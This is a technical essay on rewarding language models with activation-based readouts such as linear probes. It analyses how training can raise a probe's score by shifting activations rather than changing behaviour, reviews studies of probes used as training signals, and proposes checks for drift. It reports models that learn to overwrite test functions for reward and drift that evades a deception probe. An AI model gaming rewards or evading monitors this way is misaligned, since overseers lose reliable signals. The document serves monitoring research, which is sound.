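Sarkar and Deka define causal dimensionality as the effective rank of JᵀJ averaged over texts, where J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the activations. That quantity would be useful for judging a readout, but they did not calculate any Jacobians. For sparse autoencoders of seven sizes, they instead counted the features whose estimated effect on the output exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold so that 2% of the features in the smallest autoencoder, or 328, would pass.

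Each autoencoder was twice as large as the one before, and the counts were 328, 240, 171, 532, 488, 763 and 1,427. The estimate of 1,990 is the level at which a curve fitted to the last four counts flattens out. The counts show no sign of flattening, since the last is nearly double the one before. The bootstrap interval runs from 545 to 5,130, although the quantity can't exceed 2,304.

The count can exceed the number of dimensions because several features may point in nearly the same direction. Another set of autoencoders, which did not hold the number of active features constant, gave counts of up to 28,801. The count also depends strongly on the autoencoder. When Sarkar and Deka replaced the trained encoder with a random one, the count rose from 328 to 3,040, though the layer and its Jacobian stayed the same. In a toy model where they knew the 50 directions that affected the output, the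 trained autoencoders recovered none of them.

They also report a participation ratio of about 280. This ratio measures how evenly the estimated effects are spread over the features and doesn't require a threshold, but it too describes the features, not the eigenvalues of a Jacobian.

Their comparison across eight layers does not help with choosing a layer, because they reset the threshold at each one so that 2% of the features, or 328, always passed. The threshold fell by a factor of 20 from layer 1 to layer 23, which shows that the estimated effects of single features were smaller at later layers. It does not show how many directions were weakly read.

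#### The share of 86 to 94%

Venkatesh and Kurapath recorded activations on 200 prompts at three depths and calculated their covariance. They counted the singular values of the covariance matrix above 0.01 and treated all other directions as null. This method finds the directions along which activations vary, but a direction can have a large effect even if ordinary activations rarely move along it. They acknowledge that they did not check directly whether their null space matches that of the Jacobian.

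A small set of prompts guarantees a large null share. The covariance matrix of 200 activations has rank at most 199, so at least 95% of the directions in a stream of width 4,096 will appear null, whatever the model does with them.

The published percentages also do not match the formula given for them, (d − rank)/d. They equal 1 − rank/1,000. The given formula yields about 98.5% for ranks of 57 to 63 in Llama-3.1-8B, and 93 to 94% for ranks of 116 to 139 in Qwen2.5-3B, with its stated width of 2,048.

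A direction perpendicular to a steering vector can still affect the model's output. Venkatesh and Kurapath added perpendicular vectors of the same length as the steering vector. These changed Llama's logits 54 to 84% as much as the steering vector did, and Qwen's 85 to 105% as much. These results don't rule out a large null space, since a random vector nearly always has some component outside it. But the share of 86 to 94% isn't a reliable estimate of how many directions activations can shift in without changing the output.

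### Compensation by later weights

So far the layers after the readout have stayed fixed. Training usually changes them too, and they can learn to ignore a shift or subtract it. Venkatesh and Kurapath give the algebra for a simple network. If the activation changes from h to Ah, for an invertible matrix A, and the next layer's weight matrix changes from W to WA⁻¹, the next layer computes the same result. A constant shift is just as easy to absorb, because changing the bias from b to b − Wδ gives

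W(h + δ) + b − Wδ = Wh + b

In a transformer, the residual stream also carries δ past the next layer, so every later module might have to adjust. It is simpler for one layer to subtract the shift. Suppose a layer before the readout adds δ and the first module after the readout adds −δ. The readout measures the whole shift, while the rest of the model receives the same activations as before. Only the module that subtracts δ has to compensate for it in its input. Even a shift along a direction that strongly affects thirty later layers could then require little adjustment.

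A KL penalty on the output can train a later layer to subtract the shift. Let c now be a trainable bias that a later module adds to the stream, and suppose for simplicity that nothing reads the stream between the readout and that point. If G describes the layers that follow, the change in output is

½ (δ + c)ᵀ G (δ + c)

With a penalty weight of 1 and a step size η, each training step adds η(w − G(δ + c)) to δ and −ηG(δ + c) to c. Along an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue gᵢ > 0, the remaining shift δᵢ + cᵢ settles at wᵢ/(2gᵢ). After that, δᵢ still grows by ηwᵢ/2 per step. Without compensation, δᵢ would stop at wᵢ/gᵢ.

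With the compensating bias, raising the score by 2 in the earlier four-dimensional example takes about 31 steps instead of 65 and changes the output by 0.06 nats instead of 0.24. The shift at the readout is about (1.13, 0.90, 1.53, 0.31), so much of it lies in the two directions that the later layers respond to most strongly. The output penalty no longer prevents a shift in those directions, because it also trains the later bias to cancel the shift. G measured before training would therefore badly overestimate how much the output has to change.

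A constant bias can't cancel a shift that varies between texts, but a later layer can read the stream's component along a direction v and subtract it, much as layer 31 does in LLaMA2-7B. This would also remove any ordinary information the stream held along v, so the compensation may be incomplete.

An early readout leaves more later weights that can compensate for a shift in the activations. After the last layer, only the final normalisation and the final matrix remain, and the matrix usually has no bias that could subtract a constant shift. Training could make the matrix ignore the shifted direction, but only if the run updates the matrix, and the model would then lose any useful information in that direction. The advantage of a late readout may not grow steadily with depth, however, because a single trainable layer is enough to cancel a simple shift.

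*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) provides indirect evidence that models can reorganise their activations in this way. It describes probes whose performance fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. An affine map (a matrix plus a constant), fitted without labels to pairs of old and new activations, restored the probes' performance in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance. So the information was still present, but in different directions. These experiments did not train on a readout reward, and they do not show that later layers cancelled a shift.

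The harmfulness experiments in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* moved activations across a fixed probe's boundary, but the output could have stayed much the same because the change had little effect on the later layers, because those layers learned to compensate for it, or both. To distinguish these explanations, one can run the trained model's activations at the readout layer through the later layers of the frozen copy. If the frozen layers give a very different output from the trained ones, training has changed how the later layers respond to those activations. If both give the same output as before training, compensation was not needed.

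### Compare candidate layers

Each layer has its own probe, so comparing layers requires a common scale. Let R be the typical length of the activations at a layer and D the standard deviation of the readout's score there. Replacing w with Rw/D and G with R²G expresses the shift as a fraction of the activation's length and the rise in score as a number of standard deviations. For each layer, one can then plot the smallest change in output that raises the score by one standard deviation against the length of the shift. The calculation should include the predictions of later tokens. Otherwise, readouts at early layers will look easier to raise than they are.

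The few results on depth give mild support to later readouts. Wang and colleagues found that avoiding strongly read directions reduced side effects at early and middle layers of their 8B models, but had no significant benefit about three-quarters of the way through. In GPT-2 Small, it helped at every layer they tested. At the deep layers of the 8B models, the benefit was greater for concepts whose directions were spread more widely over the eigenvectors of G, with rank correlations of 0.50 and 0.62. So how widely w is spread over these eigenvectors matters as well as the depth. An ordinary probe with an unread part could still be easy to raise at these deep layers.

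None of these studies trained a model to raise readouts at several depths and compared the results, so they do not support a rule such as placing the readout two-thirds of the way through the model. A low effective rank is also not enough reason to reject a layer. It is better to start with the layers where the probe is accurate on new text and, among those, to prefer the ones where raising the score requires the largest change in output. The perturbation test can then check whether the calculation holds for larger shifts. If two layers give similar results and the run trains the layers between them, the later one is preferable because fewer trained weights after it can compensate for the change in activations.

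## Allow for width and superposition

A wider residual stream has more directions in which activations can shift, but a wider model also has more attention heads and neurons in its later layers to read those directions. Whether extra width makes a readout easier to raise depends on which grows faster. Superposition complicates this comparison, because a model that stores more features than it has dimensions may read every direction at least slightly, while small changes along most of them still have little or no effect on its output.

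### The unread part of a random direction

Suppose that w is a unit vector in a random direction, and that the later layers leave k of the stream's d dimensions unread. The squared components of w add up to 1 and all have the same expected value, so each is 1/d on average. The unread part w_N has k of these components, which gives

E‖w_N‖² = k/d

For a random w, raising the score by c without changing the output to first order therefore takes a shift of length about c√(d/k) along w_N.

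| Width d | Read directions | Unread directions k | k/d | Length of the free shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 900 | 124 | 0.12 | 2.87c |
| 4,096 | 900 | 3,196 | 0.78 | 1.13c |
| 4,096 | 3,600 | 496 | 0.12 | 2.87c |

If the later layers read 900 directions at both widths, going from 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions shortens the free shift by more than half. Its length is then not much more than c, the length of the shortest shift of any kind that raises the score by c. If the later layers read 88% of the directions at both widths, the length of the free shift doesn't change. For most random directions, ‖w_N‖² is close to its average, with a standard deviation of only 0.014 at a width of 1,024.

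The same rule holds for directions that are only weakly read. The lowest penalty for a given rise in the score depends on wᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹w. For a random w, the average of this quantity is the mean of 1/(gᵢ + λ) over all d eigenvalues gᵢ of G. A wider stream with the same proportions of large and small eigenvalues has the same mean, so its extra dimensions make no difference to the penalty.

These lengths are for a fixed rise c, but the normal spread of the score can depend on the width. If activations varied equally in all directions, at a typical distance R from their mean, the score of a random w would have a standard deviation of R/√d. Raising the score by one standard deviation would take a free shift of R/√k. With 88% of the directions read, that shift is 0.09R at a width of 1,024 and 0.045R at 4,096, so the wider stream would be easier to exploit even if the share of directions read stayed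 the same. But real activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, and the score of a probe that uses those directions has much the same spread at any width.

### Whether read directions increase with width

Designers usually add heads and neurons in proportion to width, so a wide model's weight matrices can read as large a share of the stream as a narrow model's. But a task may need only a fixed number of directions, so extra width could go unused.

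Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, varied the width of a model while keeping its task the same. They trained four-layer transformers on short sequences produced by three simulated agents that passed messages around a circle. At widths of 60, 120 and 240, five principal components (the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most) explained 80% of the variance after the last layer, and the number needed for 95% hardly changed. When they varied the number of agents instead, the number of dimensions in use grew roughly in proportion to it.

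This is good evidence that the task determined how many directions the activations used, but it is weak evidence about large models. Keeping track of three agents separately requires at most 24 dimensions, so even the narrowest transformer had more than it needed. A language model has far more to represent, and wider models usually learn more. The study also measured how activations vary, not which directions the model reads. As Ehrlich and colleagues point out, ranks based on variance can't be used to count features stored in superposition.

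*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* reports a similar pattern in language models. It sets aside the directions along which prompts differ most and measures the effective rank of the rest of the activation. In ten instruction-tuned models with widths from 2,880 to 8,192, this rank was between 33 and 65, and the two widest models were near the middle of the range. The prompts mattered more than the width. The effective rank of the leading directions was about 4 on questions with short, fixed answers and about 14 on story openings. A larger and more varied set of texts might therefore reveal more directions in use at every width.

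Sarkar and Deka compared Gemma-2-2B, which has a width of 2,304, with Gemma-2-9B, which has a width of 3,584. Their main result was that both models had 328 autoencoder features with a large estimated effect. But as in their comparison of layers, they reset the threshold for each model so that the top 2% of features, or 328, passed, which means any two models would have matched.

Sarkar and Deka acknowledge this and rely instead on the distribution of the estimated effects. When they applied the 9B model's threshold to the 2B model, 336 features passed. This comparison could have failed, so it is better evidence. But it shows how effects are spread over equal numbers of autoencoder features, not how many directions those features span. The scale of the estimates also depends on the run. In the paper's main experiment, the same percentile gave a threshold for the 2B model about 12 times lower.

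The answer affects how long the free shift is. If the later layers read 1,990 directions in both models, the free shift for a random w would be 2.7c long in Gemma-2-2B and 1.5c long in Gemma-2-9B. The figure of 1,990 is the paper's uncertain estimate for the smaller model. Testing whether it holds for the larger one would require repeating the measurements there with autoencoders of several sizes, which Sarkar and Deka leave to future work.

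The final matrix provides some evidence that the number of read directions increases with a model's width, d. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, examined this matrix in OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They scaled each token's vector to unit length and averaged the squared dot products between different tokens' vectors. The average fell roughly in proportion to 1/d.

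When there are many more unit vectors than dimensions, one divided by this average is approximately their participation ratio, a measure of how many dimensions the vectors fill. The result therefore implies that token vectors fill more dimensions in wider models, roughly in proportion to the width. However, this calculation gives rare and common tokens equal weight. It also covers only the last step of the model, so it does not show how strongly the layers after an early readout respond to the added directions.

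None of these studies measured G at several widths, so the share of read directions in large models is unknown. To find out, one could scale the activations of several models from one family to the same length and average vᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹v over random unit vectors v at matching depths. If the average rises with width, wider models in that family leave a larger share of directions unread or weakly read.

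### Why a fitted probe is not a random direction

The unread share of w can be much smaller or much larger than k/d, because w is fitted to separate the labels. For instance, fitting with ordinary regularisation gives almost no weight to directions in which the activations never vary, however many there are.

The fitting method can also favour directions with little variance. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical way to separate two classes, uses

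w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the two classes and Σ is the covariance within a class. Suppose there are two independent directions, and that later layers read only the first. The class averages differ by 1 in the first direction, where the variance is 4, and by 0.2 in the second, where it is 0.04. The fitted w is then proportional to (0.25, 5), so more than 99% of its squared length is unread. A readout made by subtracting the averages without dividing by the variance is proportional to (1, 0.2), and only 4% of its squared length is unread. To raise the score by one standard deviation along the unread direction, the activation has to shift by 0.22 for the fitted readout and by 10 for the difference of averages.

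Ehrlich and colleagues met this problem when they tried to change their transformers' predictions. A linear probe could recover the ideal predictor's beliefs about each agent's hidden state almost perfectly from the activations after the last layer. But to replace one belief with another, they had to use vectors other than the probe's, found by fitting the activations as a function of the beliefs. Adding those vectors moved the predictions about 98% of the way to the correct ones for the new belief. The directions the probes read had an average overlap of only 0.05 with the directions in these vectors. Ehrlich and colleagues suspect that probes sometimes fit low-variance directions that correlate with a belief but have little influence on the output. Their transformers were very small, but training could easily raise a reward based on such a probe without changing the predictions.

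Comparing a fitted probe with random directions shows whether fitting has made the probe's readout easier or harder to raise. One can scale w to unit length and divide wᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹w by its average over random unit vectors. A ratio above 1 means that w puts more weight on directions that later layers respond to only weakly than a random direction does on average. In the earlier four-dimensional example with λ = 0.01, the quantity is 13.9 for w and averages 37.8 for random directions, so the ratio is 0.37.

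### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property of the text, such as being written in French, that the model represents by a direction in the stream. A stream of width d has only d perpendicular directions, so if a model represents more than d features, some of their directions must overlap.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a later work by Elhage and colleagues, examines when a network does this. The network compresses a list of feature values x into a vector with fewer dimensions, h = Wx, and tries to recover them with

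y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In one experiment, five features of unequal importance shared two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, training gave a separate dimension to each of the two most important and left out the other three. When each feature was zero 90% of the time, the network stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

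Overlap between feature directions causes interference. If one feature in a regular pentagon has the value 1 and the others are zero, the readings along the five directions are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a bias of −0.31 removes the small positive ones, though it also reduces the active feature's reading to 0.69. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes this suppression of small interference as essential for recovering the features. The suppression works well only when few features are active at once, because interference from several active features can add up.

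Superposition doesn't guarantee that a network represents every feature. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes toy networks that store more features than they have dimensions but still leave some out. A network that represents no more features than it has dimensions can keep the features' directions perpendicular and may have dimensions left over.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) shows how much the threshold matters with an example in which two features share one dimension. One feature adds 1 to it and the other subtracts 1. If each is active 1% of the time, a linear readout can recover at most half of each feature's variance, while a ReLU for each sign recovers about 99%, because the ReLUs fail only when both features are active.

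A linear probe has no threshold, so every part of a shift in the activations counts towards its score, even parts too small for later layers to respond to. Superposition can therefore let a readout rise without changing the output, even when later layers read every direction at least slightly.

### Every shift disturbs many features slightly

Suppose n unit feature directions are spread evenly through the stream. Shi and colleagues show that an even spread gives the lowest possible total squared overlap between features. The squared overlaps of any unit vector v with all n features then add up to exactly n/d. With 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the total is 24.4 whichever way v points. If later layers read every feature linearly and with equal strength, G would be the same in all directions, and no shift could raise the score with less effect on those layers than a shift along w.

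Thresholds change this because they respond to the size of each overlap and not to the total. A random direction has a typical overlap of 1/√d with any one feature, which is 0.016 at a width of 4,096. The largest overlap among n features is about

√(2 ln n / d)

or 0.075 for 100,000 features, a slight overestimate at this size. If nothing else were active, a shift of length 6 would therefore raise the largest reading by about 0.45. A threshold of 0.5 would filter it out, but a threshold of 0.4 would not.

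Ordinary interference uses up part of this allowance. Suppose s features are active on a text, each with a value of 1, and later layers respond to a feature only when its reading exceeds a threshold τ. For an inactive feature, the overlaps with the s active ones add up to a reading with a standard deviation of about √(s/d). A random shift of length t increases this to √((s + t²)/d). The largest of n such readings stays below the threshold as long as

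t² < τ²d/(2 ln n) − s

A shift of length t therefore causes as much interference as t² extra active features. If the right side is negative, ordinary interference already crosses some thresholds, and the model has no room for a shift that leaves its behavior unchanged. The table starts from d = 4,096, n = 100,000, s = 20 and τ = 0.5, then changes one number at a time.

| Case | Longest shift that activates no new feature |
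|---|---|
| Starting values | 4.9 |
| 10 active features | 5.9 |
| 40 active features | 2.1 |
| Threshold of 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Threshold of 0.6 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 features in total | 6.0 |
| 1 million features in total | 4.1 |
| Width of 2,048 | 1.5 |
| Width of 8,192 | 8.3 |

The total number of features matters least, because only its logarithm enters the formula. Increasing it a hundredfold shortens the longest shift by less than a third. Doubling the width lengthens the longest shift from 4.9 to 8.3, even though every direction is read at both widths. But a wider model might also activate more features at once, or have lower thresholds and so lose less of each active feature. Either change would shorten the longest shift again.

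Shifts of these lengths can make a readout wrong. Suppose a truth probe has a cosine of 0.9 with the direction of a truth feature that later layers use, and the rest of w points in a random direction. The score rises by 0.9 when the feature switches on. A shift with no component along the feature needs a length of 0.9/√(1 − 0.9²) = 2.1 to raise the score by the same amount. This is well within the limit of 4.9, so the readout could score a false claim like a true one without activating the truth feature or any other. If w matched the feature exactly, no such shift would exist, because any rise in the score would also raise the feature's reading.

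Shifts within this limit can still affect the output. The 20 active features have already crossed their thresholds, so later layers pass on any change in their readings. A random shift of length 4.9 typically changes each reading by 0.08. A shift designed for a single text could avoid all 20 directions with almost no increase in length, but a uniform shift would have to avoid every direction that is active on at least one text. The final matrix has no thresholds, so it also passes on small changes. If its token vectors had length 1 and random directions, the random shift would change each logit by about 0.08 and the output by at most about 0.003 nats on average. This bound would grow with the square of the token vectors' length.

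Normalisation sets a further limit. An activation made of 20 nearly perpendicular features of strength 1 has a length of about 4.5. Adding a perpendicular shift of 2.1 before normalisation reduces everything else the next module reads to 91% of its original size, and a shift of 4.9 reduces it to 67%.

Real features are not random directions. In the toy networks that Liu and colleagues trained, frequent features were nearly perpendicular, but rarer ones overlapped more. The part of the probe that the example treats as random may consist of other features that correlate with truth, such as a confident tone, and later layers may respond to those features. The plateaus measured in language models are consistent with this, though they may have other causes. The formula is best used to see which quantities matter, and the perturbation test to measure how far a particular shift can go before it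 changes what the model does.

### Evidence that low-variance directions are in use

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* provides evidence that a large model does not have thousands of idle directions, even though the studies of effective rank might suggest that it does. The paper divides each activation into perpendicular parts. One lies along the final matrix's vector for the token the model is about to predict, and two more cover up to 28 directions along which prompts differ most. The remainder, which the paper calls the complement, covers thousands of directions with little variance in each.

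The experiment randomly shuffled the complement's coordinates and flipped their signs about an eighth of the way through ten instruction-tuned models. This roughly preserves the complement's length but randomizes its direction. On 84 varied prompts, only 6.1% of the models' continuations stayed the same, and 64.8% differed starting at the first token. Halving the complement's length without changing its direction left 38.8% of continuations the same.

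After shuffling, about 74% of all continuations were minor rewordings or reframings of the original, 15% changed the kind of response or its stance, and 2.5% broke down into nonsense. The low-variance directions therefore help determine which sensible continuation the model writes. If a readout reward shifted these directions, the text could look normal and still differ from what the model would otherwise have written.

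The comparison between shuffling and halving exaggerates how much direction matters, because shuffling is the larger change. Shuffling makes the complement nearly perpendicular to its original direction, which moves the activation by about 1.4 times the complement's length, while halving moves it by 0.5 times that length. If the model were equally sensitive to both directions of change, the quadratic formula would predict a KL divergence eight times as large for shuffling. The measured divergences were 2.85 nats for shuffling and 0.047 for halving, a factor of 60, so direction probably matters too. But the quadratic formula is unreliable for changes this large, and shuffling also disrupts the average activation common to all prompts, much of which lies in the complement.

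Shuffling thousands of directions at once cannot show that the model reads each of them. If only 100 of them mattered, the continuations would still change. Smaller interventions, repeated at every generated token about 70% of the way through the model, give a more detailed picture:

- Rotating 12 random directions left most continuations essentially the same. At a width of 4,096, 12 random directions hold only about 0.3% of the activation's squared length, so this was a small change.
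- Rotating the 33 to 51 directions of the complement with the most variance between prompts usually kept the type of response but changed its content. On average, the text first differed after about six tokens.
- Rotating up to 64 directions along which the complement changed most from one token to the next made 92.3% of the outputs incoherent or otherwise unusable.

The last result supports the earlier objection to Venkatesh and Kurapath's count, which treated low-variance directions as unread. The stratification study chose its complement by comparing activations at the final token of each prompt. Directions along which those activations hardly vary between prompts can still carry information the model depends on at every step of generation.

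These experiments are compatible with small shifts having little effect within a limited region. In the calculation with 20 active features, shuffling the whole activation would move it by about 6.3, which exceeds the limit of 4.9, and would also scramble the active features.

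## Find out whether activations or behaviour moved

A rise in the readout's average score during training can come from better text, a shift in activations, or both. Five checks help to tell these apart. They require saving a copy of the weights, a set of labelled texts, and probes fitted at several layers before training starts. It also helps to train a second model with the same data and settings but without the readout reward, because ordinary training moves activations too.

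### Score the same text with both models

To measure the representation drift, take answers that the model wrote before training and answers that it wrote afterwards, and run both sets through both the frozen copy and the trained model. In the birth-date example, the four average scores might be:

| | Scored by the frozen copy | Scored by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Text from before training | −1.2 | +0.6 |
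| Text from after training | −0.6 | +1.0 |

The training log would show only the total rise of 2.2, from −1.2 to +1.0. On the frozen copy, the new text scores 0.6 higher than the old text, because the model now writes the right year 30% of the time instead of 10%. The drift on the new text is 1.6, so almost three quarters of the rise came from the activations. The drift on the old text is 1.8. If the two drifts were far apart, the size of the drift would depend on the text.

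It's best to calculate the drift separately for true and false claims, and to divide each result by the standard deviation of the frozen copy's scores. The raw score s is preferable to a probability if it's available, because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1.

The AUC of the original probe can't replace this measurement because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every score rises by 3, the AUC stays the same. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) fits a linear probe that separates harmful from benign prompts in the original model, then applies it after a fine-tuning attack that uses a few samples to weaken the model's refusals. Over 72 measurements on six fine-tuned models, the AUC was still between 0.750 and 0.995. But in 49 of the 72, the probe's original threshold classified at most 60% of prompts correctly, because the scores had moved past it.

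That attack did not use the probe. Scores can therefore cross a threshold even when the fine-tuning has nothing to do with the readout, which is the main reason to train a second model for comparison.

### Refit the probe

If the score has drifted, you can check whether the concept is still linearly present at that layer by fitting a new probe to the trained model's activations. It is better to fit and test the probe on the saved texts, because the model's new answers may contain too few false claims. If they do, a low AUC on those answers would not be evidence about the representation.

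*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (ICML 2026) compares training against a fixed probe with training against probes that are updated as the model changes. The longer *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* describes the same design, so it is safest to count the two as one piece of evidence. The experiments start from two models that comply with harmful requests: a version of Llama 3 8B without its refusal behaviour, and Mistral 7B, which has no moderation mechanism. A probe at layer 19 learns to separate 750 harmful answers from 750 benign ones. Each of 50 updates then pushes the activations for answers to eight harmful and eight benign prompts to the benign side of the probe's boundary. A KL penalty on ordinary instructions limits other changes.

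In the fixed-probe runs described earlier, the answers stayed largely harmful while the activations on harmful and benign answers shifted together. On Llama, the activations on harmful answers crossed the probe's boundary within the first few updates. A refitted probe still separated the two groups, so the model had kept the information the probe was meant to detect.

The other runs updated the probe after every change to the model, either by continuing from the probe's current weights or by refitting it from scratch. Both methods reduced harmfulness substantially. In the runs that continued from current weights with a single linear probe, new linear probes reached an AUC of 0.87 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama at the checkpoints chosen for further analysis. Refitting from scratch gave similar values for the best layer, though some later layers became harder to read.

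The likely reason for the difference is that the updated probe learns from the same labelled answers, run through the current model. If all activations shift by δ, the probe's constant b can change to cancel the shift, and the harmful answers score as harmful again. To keep the loss low, the model has to make its own answers resemble the benign examples more than the harmful ones, and one way to do that is to write different answers.

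#### How much rotation to expect

The updated probes rotated by up to about 90° during training. Other kinds of training also rotate probe directions. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports rotations of up to 35° after distillation into a reasoning model or tuning into a chat model. A probe fitted on the original model kept a similar AUC on both. The cosines from the GRPO runs described earlier that passed no gradient through a probe correspond to rotations of about 41° to 64°.

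The fairest baseline is a probe refitted on the same texts in the comparison model, because new samples alone can change the fitted direction.

#### Words can be enough

A refitted probe may recognise harmful texts by their vocabulary alone. In the study of weakened refusals, a classifier given only the words in each prompt reached an AUC of 0.834 to 0.846. The original probe did better in 67 of the 72 measurements. But *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* finds that much of a probe's advantage over a word-only classifier disappears on an independent set of prompts. On that set, the probes flag 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful.

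In the harmfulness experiments, Llama answered a request about bombs with a harmless dessert recipe after training with updated probes. A new probe scored the answer as benign on average, but its highest scores were on the word "bomb". This is a reason to fit a word-only classifier to the same labels. If the classifier reaches 0.84 and the refitted probe 0.85, the probe's score is little evidence that the model still represents harmfulness itself.

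### Compare drift across layers

Measuring drift at several depths shows whether it is concentrated at the scored layer or spread through the model. This requires fitting the probes for all layers before training, on the same labelled texts, and applying them to both models afterwards.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) made this comparison in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems. A correct solution earned 3 points, but the model could earn the same reward by overwriting the function that runs the tests. A probe at layer 22 of 36, fitted on separate examples of deception, subtracted 3 points whenever its score passed a threshold. The probe affected training only through this penalty, and no gradient passed through it. Because the penalty applied to high scores, drift had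 to be negative to raise the reward.

Over ten seeds of 400 updates each, the mean drift was −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.37 to −0.12. Most runs still ended with the model overwriting the tests. The drift began after cheating had become common, so measuring it at regular intervals is more informative than measuring it only at the end.

This is fairly strong evidence that activations can drift in a direction that raises the reward when training uses only the text term of the gradient. The self-reinforcing loop described earlier could produce this drift, but the experiment does not show whether it did.

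#### Where the drift occurred

The probes at the other layers gave a distinctive pattern:

| Layer | Drift after training |
|---|---|
| 9 | None |
| 18 | Some |
| 22 (the layer in the reward) | Clear |
| 27 | Slightly positive |
| 35 | Slightly positive |

Ordinary reinforcement learning moves activations in a different pattern. If activations have the same length R before and after GRPO, the cosines in *Beyond Fixed Directions* correspond to shifts of 0.14R at layer 1 and 1.01R at layer 28. If the drift in the programming runs were only a side effect of this general movement, we would expect to see it at layers 27 and 35 too. The drift is instead concentrated near layer 22, which suggests that the reward caused it.

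The comparison has limits, because it involves a different model and a different measure. A cosine includes movement in every direction, and most of that movement may not affect the readout. For a linear readout, one can measure how closely the shift follows w:

alignment = √d · (w·δ) / (‖w‖ ‖δ‖)

This value is usually between about −2 and +2 for a shift in a random direction. For a shift exactly along w, it is √d, or 64 at a width of 4,096. Activations do not change in purely random directions during training, so the same value should be calculated for the comparison model.

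Wong and colleagues also ran a version close to such a comparison. They left answers that the probe flagged out of the policy-gradient update instead of penalising them. These runs showed no drift, although the model still learned to overwrite the tests in some of them. Training on these problems for 400 updates therefore doesn't seem to be enough by itself to lower the probe's score on a given text. Among the penalised runs, drift tended to be greater when the penalty made up more of the reward early in training, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.24) and explained only about 6% of the variation.

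#### Drift that is local to one layer

Training might cause local drift by shifting activations in directions that have little effect on later layers. The score at layer 22 would then fall while the later layers and the output stayed much the same. But the same pattern could have other causes. Later layers might read the shift and subtract it, as in the earlier calculation with a compensating bias. Or the shift might continue to the end of the model in a direction that the probes at layers 27 and 35 don't detect. A shift that no later layer reads does this, because the residual stream carries it onward unchanged.

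The probe is also nonlinear. It passes each token's activation through a small network with 100 hidden units and then weights the tokens with attention. There is no single direction w, because the change that lowers the score most differs from token to token, and the score can also fall if the attention moves to other tokens. For a small shift, the gradient of the score at each activation can replace w in the earlier formulas, but this approximation may be poor for a drift of −0.24 in the final score.

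#### Drift without bad behaviour

Wong and colleagues also fitted a probe on programming answers from three earlier runs in which the model had learned to cheat. When they repeated training with those seeds, this probe prevented cheating and the mean drift was 0.00. With seven new seeds, it again suppressed cheating, but the drift was −0.32 (95% confidence interval −0.36 to −0.27). So a model can learn to lower the probe's score on the same text even when it mostly behaves well.

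In another run, a probe with a low threshold flagged about 60% of the answers at the start, all of them wrongly. The model never learned to overwrite the tests, but the drift gradually reached −0.2, and by the end the probe flagged almost nothing. The drift made the probe more accurate on that run's answers by removing false alarms, but it might also have stopped the probe from detecting real cheating.

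### Steer along the readout direction before and after training

Adding the readout direction w to the activations and checking whether the text changes shows whether later layers respond to w. Doing this before and after training shows whether their response has changed. Each test needs random vectors of the same length as w for comparison, since any large shift can disturb the model.

In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (2026), a Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy ran both tests on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine three or four given numbers into an equation that equals a target. A program can check every answer exactly. They first trained the model with this check as the reward, then fitted a linear probe to the layer-16 activations at the token that ends the model's reasoning. The probe predicted whether the answer would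 be correct with an AUC of 0.98.

They then made the probe's estimate the entire reward for another 100 updates. The activations came from a reference copy of the model, but the code replaced that copy with the latest version every round, so the score for a given text could change between rounds. With a permanently frozen copy, it would have stayed the same.

The probe's average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while accuracy in the training log fell from 57% to 32%. On separate problems, first-answer accuracy fell from 55% to 24%. In a second run, which started from a model trained only on worked examples, accuracy on separate problems fell from 29% to 7%.

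The model's writing changed a great deal, so a shift only in unread directions can't explain these results. Such a shift would have raised the score without changing the answers. In the second run, every answer contained at least three of seven stock features of careful reasoning, such as "step by step" or "therefore", compared with 15% of answers from the model used to fit the probe. The number of these features had a correlation of 0.32 with correctness in that model's answers, but only 0.03 after training on the probe. The probe had evidently learned to associate this style with correct answers, and the model learned to produce that style.

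#### The steering results

For the steering test, Yeung and Ramaswamy added the probe's direction to the activation at the same token and let the model finish its answer. A strength of 1 means the added vector was as long as an average activation. The table gives the accuracy of the answers before and after the first of the two runs that used the probe as the reward.

| Strength | Before, probe direction | Before, random direction | After, probe direction | After, random direction |
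|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.7% | 57.7% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| 0.5 | 56.7% | 63.9% | 25.3% | 21.1% |
| 1 | 59.8% | 57.7% | 25.3% | 17.0% |
| 2 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 17.5% | 22.7% |

Before training on the probe, its direction had no more effect than a random one. Afterwards, at strength 1, accuracy was 8.3 percentage points higher with the probe direction than with a random one. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that training gave the direction some causal effect. They also tested a second direction that predicted correctness but was nearly perpendicular to the first and played no part in the reward. At strength 1, accuracy was 1.5 points lower with this direction than with a random one.

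If this effect is real, it is further evidence against a purely unread shift, because adding an unread direction shouldn't change the answers. It would mean that training either strengthened the later layers' response to w or moved the activations to a region where those layers respond to it more.

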